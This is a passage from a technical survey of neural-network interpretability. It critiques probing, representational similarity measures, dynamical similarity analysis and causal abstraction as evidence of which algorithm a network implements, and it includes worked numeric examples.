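Many researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network has stored. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of *mutual information*, which is the amount by which the hidden states R reduce our uncertainty about a variable T:

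I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is our uncertainty about T before we see R, and H(T | R) is our uncertainty after. A probe's average prediction error puts an upper limit on H(T | R), so the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate, however complex that probe is.

The same definition leads to an awkward result. Processing data can't add information about T. Let S be the input sentence, and suppose that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. Then

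I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

The first step holds because the network computes R from S, and the second because we could in principle recover S from R. So the two quantities are equal, and the hidden states contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. The same is true for every T and every invertible re-encoding of R. The network doesn't need to be trained either. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct.

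We can see what this means by counting. Four binary inputs have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a yes/no feature assigns True or False to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 features. An unrestricted probe reads all of them from any encoding that keeps the 16 combinations distinct. The number that a linear threshold can read depends on the encoding:

| How the network stores the four inputs | Unrestricted probe | Linear threshold |
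|---|---|---|
| One neuron, holding a whole number from 0 to 15 | 65,536 | 32 |
| Four neurons, one per input | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| Sixteen neurons, one per combination | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so an unrestricted probe cannot show how the network stores a variable. The right-hand column distinguishes the encodings. With four neurons, one per input, the 1,882 readable features are about 3% of the total, and "x1 = x2" isn't one of them.

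Layer one of the hierarchical-equality network does lose information. It has only nine distinct states, so even an unrestricted probe can read at most 2⁹ = 512 features from it, and the layer has discarded more than 99% of the input's features. It has also made the two features that the algorithm needs, B1 and B2, easy to read, since they are among the 230 that a linear threshold can read.

The last row of the table shows why results from linear probes need caution. When a hidden state has enough coordinates, requiring a probe to be linear hardly restricts what it can fit. A linear threshold on 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, can almost always fit random yes/no labels on up to about 8,000 points. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore worthless as evidence, and even accuracy on new examples needs a baseline.

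Pimentel and colleagues accepted that, by their argument, what we learn from a perfect probe is about language and not about the network. But their own measurements partly reflected how easy the information was to extract from the network. They compared BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. A BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so it can't contain less information about parts of speech than a fixed vector for that word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT, because the probes had limited training data and couldn't extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction properly, but didn't attempt it themselves.

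### Three measures of what a probe finds

By then, researchers had already made several attempts to separate the information available in the network from what the probe computes itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They added a *control task*, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

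A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural-network probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

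Selectivity reflects how well a probe can memorise, but it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. A random tag depends only on the word, so a hidden state that determines the word also determines its random tag. Pimentel and colleagues add that memorisation is part of knowing a language, and see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is a prompt rather than an added classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

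Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort as well as accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know all the labels. In one version of the method, they agree in advance on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a probe that learns the pattern from few examples makes the whole message short.

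Description length can rank real tags above random ones where accuracy does the reverse. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context yet, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and description length never did. Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In a second experiment on parts of speech, replacing the trained weights above the word vectors with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

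However, the length depends on what Alice and Bob agree to beforehand. All ten probes were neural networks with one or two hidden layers, so their agreement is only weak evidence about very different probes. Voita and Titov's other version of the method counts the probe's weights toward the length and removes neurons the probe doesn't need, including input neurons. Rotating the hidden state could therefore change the measured length, even though it leaves the network's computation intact.

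Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Let V be the family of predictors a reader can use, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction error (again −log of the probability given to the truth) that any member of V achieves with access to X. The information about Y that this reader can use is

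I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest error without access to X. If V contains every predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is R², the share of the variance in Y that the predictor explains, multiplied by that variance.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Suppose all 16 inputs to the hierarchical-equality network are equally likely. Mutual information with B1 is then one bit at both the inputs and layer one, while usable information for a linear reader rises from zero at the inputs to one bit at layer one. To support a claim about stages of computation, a measure must show this kind of difference.

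The definition leaves the choice of V open. The functions the next layer can compute are a natural candidate, but they leave out what later layers do with the hidden state. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the same idea to comparisons between two sets of hidden states. They prove that a richer family never makes the two look less similar, and conclude that users have to choose the family. According to Sutter and colleagues, the probing literature never settled how to trade off a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and alignment maps raise the same problem.

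### Readable information that the network does not use

Recent studies mostly combine several controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, on hidden states randomly compressed to 64 numbers, and on short strings of characters from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training. It requires a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) instead predicts hidden states from many variables at once, which helps when a probe for one variable might be reading a correlated one.

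None of these controls shows whether later layers use what the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses Gemma-2-9B's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. They split the hidden states into features and ranked them by how closely they line up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how much they affect the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, whereas removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%.

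There may also be many equally good probes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two quite different sets of directions sorted a medical model's errors into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against 34.6% for a random control). At most one could be the set the network uses, and we can't tell which from their accuracy.

It is also hard to infer from a probe where a network uses a variable. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, succeeds at every layer, while interventions have their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction of the intervention narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15.

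### Readable steps in base-digit extraction

These examples concern single variables. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the intermediate steps of an explicit algorithm. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

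⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 1, we get 500/7 ≈ 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and 71 leaves a remainder of 1. The formula suggests an algorithm with three intermediate variables: the power B^D, the quotient N/B^D and the rounded quotient. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random seeds, gave the right answer on average 99.83% of the time for combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

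Linear probes could read all three variables from the hidden state at the token for D. The R² was 1.00 for the power at layer 0, the first of ten layers, and 0.96 for both versions of the quotient at layer 2. The final answer was most readable late in the network, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94. Predicting the power and the quotients directly from the numbers N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so the network had made them much easier to read. The variables and the order in which they appeared fitted the algorithm.

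A control weakened this evidence, because the intermediate variables were already substantially readable in the same networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap for the power, but at most about 33% for the quotients. Darade and Thorat attribute the early readability to the architecture, the way the input splits into tokens, and the structure of the data.

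They then blocked the output positions from attending to the D token at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35.06%. The output therefore depends on information taken from the D token in the early layers. But the quotients are already readable there, so this doesn't settle which information the output depends on.

Darade and Thorat tested this with an interchange intervention. At every layer, they replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a second input, the donor, but only where the output positions read them. The rest of the run, including the hidden states at the D token, kept its original values until the output positions had read the donor's information. Each donor differed from the original input in just one of N, B and D, and had a different correct answer.

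If this route carried the rounded quotient, all three kinds of donor should change the answer. The middle column below shows this prediction for the original input N = 500, B = 7, D = 1, whose answer is 1. The last column gives the average result over the inputs that Darade and Thorat tested.

| What differs in the donor | Answer if the route carried the rounded quotient | What the networks did |
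|---|---|---|
| N (520 instead of 500) | 74 mod 7 = 4 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| B (8 instead of 7) | 62 mod 7 = 6 | Kept the original answer in 100% of cases |
| D (2 instead of 1) | 10 mod 7 = 3 | Gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The output positions thus receive information from the D token about which digit to report, but nothing that depends on N or B. This refutes the claim that the network computes the quotient at the D token and passes it to the output along this route. The refutation holds for every choice of C, because the substitution replaced everything the output receives from the D token, including any encoding of the quotient, whether rotated or non-linear. The effect could have been hidden only if a second copy of the quotient reached the output by another route and overrode the first.

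A wider search found little sign of such a copy. Darade and Thorat looked for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. On average they kept 28% of the possible connections between positions, and the reduced networks still got 93.40% of answers right. In these networks, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate paths and combine only there. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all of them. These connections are therefore nearly sufficient, though other sets might be too.

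It is still unknown whether the networks implement the formula somewhere else. The output positions receive N, B and D and produce the right digit, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how. The networks might calculate the power, divide and round down there, or do something quite different. Finding a readable quotient at the output positions wouldn't decide the matter, since the quotient at the D token was readable too. Deciding it would require swapping the supposed quotient inside the output positions and checking that the answer changes as the formula requires.

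## What does similar geometry between two networks show?

Researchers use a probe to look for one named variable in one network. They can also compare two networks directly, without naming any variable. They run both on the same inputs and check whether inputs with nearby hidden states in one network also have nearby hidden states in the other. If so, the hidden states have similar geometry, but the networks may still work differently.

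Let X be the table of hidden states from one network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table from the other network. We subtract each column's mean from that column. The columns of X don't naturally correspond to the columns of Y, and the tables may have different numbers of columns, so we can't compare them by subtracting one from the other. A *representational similarity measure* avoids this problem by ignoring certain transformations of the hidden states. Choosing a measure is therefore another way of choosing the admissible class C.

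### Five measures and one example

*Linear regression* predicts X from Y with the best possible matrix B, and its score is the share of X's variance that the prediction explains. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no more can be found. The score is the average of these correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ. *Procrustes distance* rotates Y to bring it as close to X as possible and measures the remaining gap.

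The other two measures compare relations between inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) for neural networks. CKA takes the dot product of every pair of hidden states within each network and measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does much the same with a dissimilarity such as distance, but usually compares only the rank order.

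Suppose three inputs have hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in one network. In the other, the second coordinate is ten times as large, so the states are (1, 0), (0, 10) and (−1, −10). In the table, ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and Q is a rotation.

| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² | Invertible linear maps of Y; rotations and uniform scaling of X | 1 in both directions |
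| CCA | (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p | Invertible linear maps of X and of Y | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | min_Q ‖X − YQ‖ | Rotations | 12.6 |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotations and uniform scaling | 0.80 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Rank correlation between the two lists of distances | Rotations, uniform scaling, and any increasing function of the distances | 0.87 |

For CKA the steps are:

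- XᵀX has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its size is √10 ≈ 3.16.
- YᵀY has the rows (2, 10) and (10, 200), so its size is √40,204 ≈ 200.5.
- YᵀX has the rows (2, 1) and (10, 20), and its squared entries add up to 505.
- CKA is therefore 505 / (3.16 × 200.5) ≈ 0.80.

For RSA, the distances between the three points are √2, √5 and √5 in one network and √101, √104 and √401 in the other. The rankings differ only because the tie in the first network is gone in the second. Squaring every distance would keep their order and leave the score at 0.87. But applying an increasing function to a neuron's value (a monotone reparametrization) can change the score, as multiplying by ten did here.

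### Which changes should a comparison ignore?

Whether 0.80 or 1 is the better score depends on what we want to know. Suppose the coordinates are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, which give (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) on the three inputs. Subtracting the mean, (1, 1), gives the points in the example. We get the other network by multiplying the second neuron's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, without changing what the network computes. C has to allow for this rescaling, yet CKA drops to 0.80. In wider layers it can drop much further. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and we scale one of them up without limit, the CKA between the original network and the rescaled copy approaches 0.1. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that two networks compute differently.

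Kornblith and colleagues grant that an invertible linear map, if the next layer undoes it, "does not appear to change how the network operates". They still chose a similarity measure that such maps can change, partly because of how training works. Gradient descent responds to the scale of its inputs, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of greatest variation. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps would miss this regularity. But the regularity describes what training produces, and we need a further argument to conclude anything from it about the steps of an algorithm.

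Their other reason is statistical. They prove that if a score ignores every invertible linear map, and a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, then the score is the same for all hidden states in general position. In the example, a linear map and a shift can turn any three points that are not on one line into any other three such points, so regression and CCA would have given a perfect score whatever the second network had been. To learn anything from these measures, we need many more inputs than neurons. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, found the same pattern in image networks, where measures that ignore more transformations need more inputs before their results settle.

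### A high score is not an equivalence relation

Researchers would like to sort networks into groups that work alike. Williams and colleagues point out that most similarity scores are poorly suited to this, because they are not *metrics*. A metric is a distance d that satisfies three conditions:

- d(X, Y) is 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), the *triangle inequality*.

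Regression is not symmetric, since predicting X from Y generally gives a different score from predicting Y from X. The usual dissimilarities based on CCA, CKA and RSA are symmetric but can break the triangle inequality. Procrustes distance is a metric. More generally, Williams and colleagues prove that minimising the distance over a set of rotations gives a metric whenever the set meets the conditions for an equivalence relation, as the set of neuron reorderings does.

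The distance 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, one for each network. If the angle is 30 degrees between networks A and B, 30 between B and C, and 60 between A and C, then 1 − CKA is 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50 respectively, and the last distance is more than the sum of the other two. The angle itself satisfies the inequality. Williams and colleagues fixed a common CCA score in the same way. Before the fix, violations involved 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of sampled pairs of image networks. A standard version of RSA gave violations for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions.

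Even a true metric does not divide networks into classes. If we call two networks the same when their CKA is above 0.8, A can match B and B can match C while A doesn't match C. Any other cut-off above zero on any of these distances has the same problem, because small differences add up, as they did with quicksort's pivot. The triangle inequality only limits how fast they add up. Only the relation "at distance exactly zero" is transitive. For Procrustes distance, it means that some rotation turns one set of hidden states into the other, a condition that two separately trained networks will practically never meet.

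### The same function with a different geometry

Trained networks often differ in geometry even when they learn the same task. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares many recurrent networks, which apply one update rule repeatedly, on each of three tasks. Both CKA and a variant of CCA group the networks by architecture. These scores don't show whether the architectures use different algorithms or differ only in ways that don't matter to the algorithm. Williams and colleagues cite this work when they concede that geometry may be only loosely related to the algorithm.

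Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out a case where we can say exactly how loose the tie is. Their network has two layers and no ReLU, so its output is W₂W₁x and its hidden state is W₁x. As with the values of an attention head, we can replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q. The dot product between the hidden states of two inputs x and z changes from

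xᵀW₁ᵀW₁z to xᵀW₁ᵀ(QᵀQ)W₁z,

so the geometry is only certain to stay the same if Q is a rotation. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided W₂ ignores or cancels them. With these two freedoms, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden states of a network into the outline of an elephant while it went on solving its task perfectly.

They also found two conditions that remove this freedom. If we choose, among all the perfect solutions, one with the smallest possible weights, the training data fix every dot product between hidden states. The same is true if we minimise the size of the hidden states together with the output weights. However, the two conditions generally lead to different geometries, so RSA can still show a difference between networks that compute the same function.

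Robustness to noise in the weights favours these tidy solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Since many training methods favour small weights, this may explain why similar networks so often end up with similar geometry. The similarity would then be a by-product of a preference for small or robust weights, and computing the same function does not guarantee it.

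Networks that compute different functions can also look similar under regression. If a linear network's hidden layer keeps the whole input, regression can predict any other linear network's hidden layer from it, whatever the other network computes. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, regression scores depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

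These theorems cover only linear networks, but ReLU networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit as before for every training image.

Two networks can therefore implement the same algorithm without having similar geometry. If C contains linear maps, any variable encoded in W₁x is also encoded in QW₁x, and the next layer uses it in the same way. Both networks must encode the algorithm's variables in some form that C permits, but the rest of their hidden states can differ. For example, another network could implement the same algorithm as the thirteen-neuron network without encoding which of two unequal inputs is larger.

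### Identical hidden states with different algorithms

Nor is similar geometry sufficient, even when the match is perfect at every layer. Consider two circuits, M and N, for hierarchical equality. Both compute the same three values from the inputs:

- D1 = (x1 = x2)
- B2 = (x3 = x4)
- D2, the final answer, worked out directly from all four inputs

M outputs D2, while N outputs (D1 = B2) without using D2. For every input, M and N have the same hidden state and give the same answer, so every measure in the table shows a perfect match. But if we take an input where all three values are True and force D1 to False, N's answer changes to False, as the "both equalities" algorithm requires, while M's answer stays True. N implements the algorithm with each variable in its own coordinate, but M doesn't implement it even if we allow linear maps, for the same reason that the earlier circuit with D1 and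 D2 didn't.

M and N differ only in what they do with a hidden state that no input produces, one where D1 is False but B2 and D2 are True. Similarity measures compare the states that inputs produce, so they cannot detect this difference, however many inputs are used.

### Comparing rules instead of states

For recurrent networks there is an alternative, which is to compare the update rules themselves. Two rules f and g are *topologically conjugate* if there is a continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, such that

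h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In other words, taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking a step. Halving a number and dividing it by eight are conjugate, for example, because h(x) = x³ gives (x/2)³ = x³/8. Conjugacy thus ignores how fast a system settles down, which may or may not matter to the claim we want to make.

An exact conjugacy would support a claim about algorithms much better than similar geometry does, because the equation must hold at every state, including states that no input produces. If h also matches the networks' inputs and outputs, and a map φ picks out an algorithm's variables in one network, then φ(h⁻¹(y)) picks them out in the other. The claim carries over only if C contains this combined map, which it may not if C allows only linear maps and h is far from linear.

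Researchers can't search through every continuous map, so they use approximations. *Dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a linear model to each system, usually from short windows of its recent history. This gives two matrices, F and G, and the distance between the systems is

min_Q ‖G − QFQ⁻¹‖,

where Q ranges over rotations. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) speeds up the calculation, but keeps the assumption that an approximately orthogonal change of coordinates relates the models of equivalent systems.

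*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that this assumption is wrong in both directions. Many conjugacies don't correspond to a rotation of the linear models. In the example of halving and dividing by eight, the simplest linear models are the numbers 1/2 and 1/8, and no rotation turns one into the other. Godara and colleagues tested this on ten versions of the logistic map, a rule of the form x → kx(1 − x). They measured the DSA distance between every pair, then applied a smooth, invertible change of coordinates to one member of each pair and measured again. A measure of conjugacy should have given the same distances, but as the change of coordinates became stronger, the correlation between the old and new DSA distances fell below 0.5.

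Allowing every rotation is also too permissive, because some rotations don't correspond to any relabelling of states. Consider one system that shifts an endless record of coin flips by one place, and another that does the same with rolls of a three-sided die. Each also carries one bit that never changes. The exact linear descriptions of these systems match under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation. But the number of states that return to their starting point after n steps is 2 × 2ⁿ for the coin and 2 × 3ⁿ for the die. A relabelling that preserved the dynamics (a conjugacy) would keep this number the same, so none exists between the two systems.

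Godara and colleagues propose trying only alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. Their method kept the correlation close to 1 in the logistic-map experiment, but they had given it a family of relabellings that included the right one. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns a smooth invertible map from the systems themselves, then measures how much the systems' directions and speeds of change still differ. Both methods require the researcher to choose which relabellings to allow before starting the comparison.

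### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva also compare hidden states, but they compare whole sets of networks because they consider two algorithms equivalent if the same networks implement both. They fix the algorithms' level of detail in advance. Otherwise, we could describe any two networks that compute the same function by the one-step algorithm "produce the output", and equivalence would mean only that they compute the same function.

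Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity, which doesn't require anyone to know what the algorithms are:

1. Make a variant of each of the two networks by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Score 1 if the first network's hidden states are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, and 0 otherwise.
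3. Do the same from the second network's side.
4. Repeat this n times and call the total s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks and their variants all come from the same set of implementations, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If the two sets are far apart, every comparison scores 1, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. To measure the distance between hidden states, each is predicted from the other with the best linear map, and the larger of the two errors is the distance. The choice of which parts to alter largely takes over the role of C, because it determines which networks count as implementing the same thing.

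Sun and Toneva first applied Congruity to their six hundred permutation detectors. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, which differ in how they check the sorted list, and 0.01 between these and the two counting algorithms. The networks for each algorithm ranged from 2 to 6 layers and from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, so a shared architecture can't explain the result. However, Sun and Toneva had trained each network to respond to interventions as a reference network compiled from the hand-written program does. Networks that learned the same algorithm independently might resemble each other less.

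They then compared language models on *indirect-object identification*, the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium solve this task with the same circuit, and that the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 across them. This fits the earlier studies, but the models in a family also share training data and a design. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the family, we would need two models from one family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same one.

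In a third experiment, they compared predicting the next token with naming a word's part of speech, both within GPT-2. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which depend mostly on syntax, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

Sun and Toneva also state that representational similarity is necessary and sufficient for equivalence, and support this with two bounds. Let D be the distance between two sets of implementations, meaning the furthest we might have to go from a network in one set to reach the nearest network in the other. Then

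D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

and

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where

- d is the distance between the two networks' hidden states;
- κ₁ and κ₂ are the diameters of the two sets, the largest distance between any two of their members;
- Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ;
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map recovers a network's output from any of its layers, or any layer from its output;
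- ω limits the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the hidden states;
- L limits how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the hidden states.

The bounds assume that all these limits exist and that the distance between circuits depends only on parts that the hidden states reveal. The upper bound also assumes that at least one implementation of the second algorithm on the first network's architecture satisfies the condition for δ₁.

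The lower bound gives no information about D. A lemma in Sun and Toneva's appendix shows that d never exceeds δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the bound's numerator is never positive, and any distance satisfies a lower bound that is zero or negative. The upper bound is valid but weak. Because it includes the diameters of the two sets, both sets must be small for it to show that they are close. The terms δ₁, δ₂ and Δ are also already in the upper bound, and d cannot exceed their sum, so finding that two networks have very similar hidden states lowers the bound by at most that sum.

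The condition on δ is also hard to meet for networks with interesting intermediate steps, because it requires a linear map to recover every layer from the output. In the thirteen-neuron network, the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both give an output of 0, but their states in layer one are 2 units apart. Any map from the output must assign both inputs the same state, so it is wrong by at least 1 for one of them, and no state in that layer is longer than 1.41. The evidence for Congruity is therefore experimental, and the strongest evidence comes from networks whose algorithms Sun and Toneva chose themselves.

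### Subspaces that recur across training runs

Much of a hidden state may be irrelevant to the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, first isolates the relevant part. The method finds directions along which the hidden states vary and to which the output is sensitive. Schiffman calls the resulting subspace an *algorithmic core* and tests whether the network still performs well with only the core, and whether it drops to near chance without it.

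The simplest test used sequences of four symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Three small transformers, trained from different random seeds, each had a three-dimensional core in a 64-dimensional hidden state. The cores were nearly perpendicular (75 to 90 degrees apart), yet their average canonical correlation was about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts each core's next state from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

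These results are less informative about algorithms than they look. The angles mean little, because we could change them at will by rotating one network's residual stream. A core that simply stores the current symbol has four distinct states, and a linear map with a shift can turn any four points that don't lie in one plane into any other four, so CCA would find a perfect correlation between any two such cores. The eigenvalues would match too, since the statistics of the sequences determine how the stored symbol changes from one step to the next. So the experiment shows that all three networks isolate the current symbol in a compact form, but it shows little about how they turn that symbol into a prediction. In another experiment, on modular addition, all the cores performed rotations, but different runs used different rotations.

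Schiffman then examined six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction largely controls whether the model gives a singular or a plural verb higher probability. Reflecting the hidden state along that direction reverses which form is more probable. Positions along it correlate at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models of different families. This is good evidence that the models share a variable for grammatical number. But any model that gets agreement right needs something like this variable shortly before it predicts the verb, and two models could compute it by different steps.

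Indirect-object identification gives better evidence of shared steps, because Schiffman found cores at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence. A matrix fitted to ordinary runs predicts the later core's state from the earlier core's state. When Schiffman swapped the earlier core between two runs, the matrix predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the later core, depending on the model. Schiffman then applied one model's matrix to another model, using a translation between their cores fitted to ordinary hidden states. The transferred matrix predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the model's own matrix and 0% when the translation was shuffled.

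Here the similarity between two models predicts how one of them responds to a swap, and this kind of evidence would have distinguished M from N. The result also makes Congruity's sharp separation of GPT-2 from Pythia on the same task harder to interpret, though the two findings are compatible. Schiffman didn't test Pythia, and the cores take up less than 5% of the hidden state's dimensions, so two models could share these steps and still have very different hidden states overall.

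## What does a match under intervention show?

Swapping part of a hidden state between two runs tests how the later layers use that part, even in states that no input produces. Probes and similarity measures can't test this. Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network and an algorithm to agree under every such swap. The definition involves both re-describing the network and discarding detail, and the admissible class C restricts only the re-description.

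### Agreement about interventions

Let N be the causal model of a network, with one variable per neuron, and let A be the algorithm. To compare them, we need a map τ from complete states of N to complete states of A, and a map ω from interventions on N to interventions on A. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(N under i)) = Run(A under ω(i)),

where Run gives the values that all the variables take. We can intervene on the network, run it and convert the final state, or we can convert the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to give the same values.

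An exact transformation doesn't require B1 to sit anywhere in particular. A *constructive abstraction* does. It gives every variable of A its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and the neurons in a group alone fix the value of its variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that three operations are enough to build any such correspondence. For the thirteen-neuron network they are:

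- *Marginalization*: drop the four neurons of layer two and compute the output directly from layer one.
- *Variable merge*: treat the first two neurons of layer one as a single variable, and the last two as another.
- *Value merge*: relabel the state (0, 0) of a pair of neurons as True, and the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as False.

The value merge covers only states that some input produces. No input puts the first two neurons in the state (1, 1), so the merge has to leave that state undefined, and the claim doesn't cover it. Reading the state as "B1 is True" because the two neurons are equal would make the claim false. If we force that state while the second pair matches, then p = 2 and q = 0, and the output is ReLU(2 − 1.98) = 0.02, which means False, but the algorithm would output True. This is why researchers test such claims with values copied from real runs instead of arbitrary numbers.

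Within those limits, the value merge can be any function of the group, so the pair (x1, x2) counts as holding B1 even in a layer that only copies the inputs. A perfect match at one layer therefore shows that the layer keeps the two pairs separate and that later layers respond correctly to each. We need a further test to show that the layer has already reduced each pair to "same" or "different".

### Carving the network into other variables

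A *translation* describes the same system through different variables. It uses an invertible map τ on complete states. If F stands for all the network's rules taken together, the rules for the new variables are

F* = τ F τ⁻¹.

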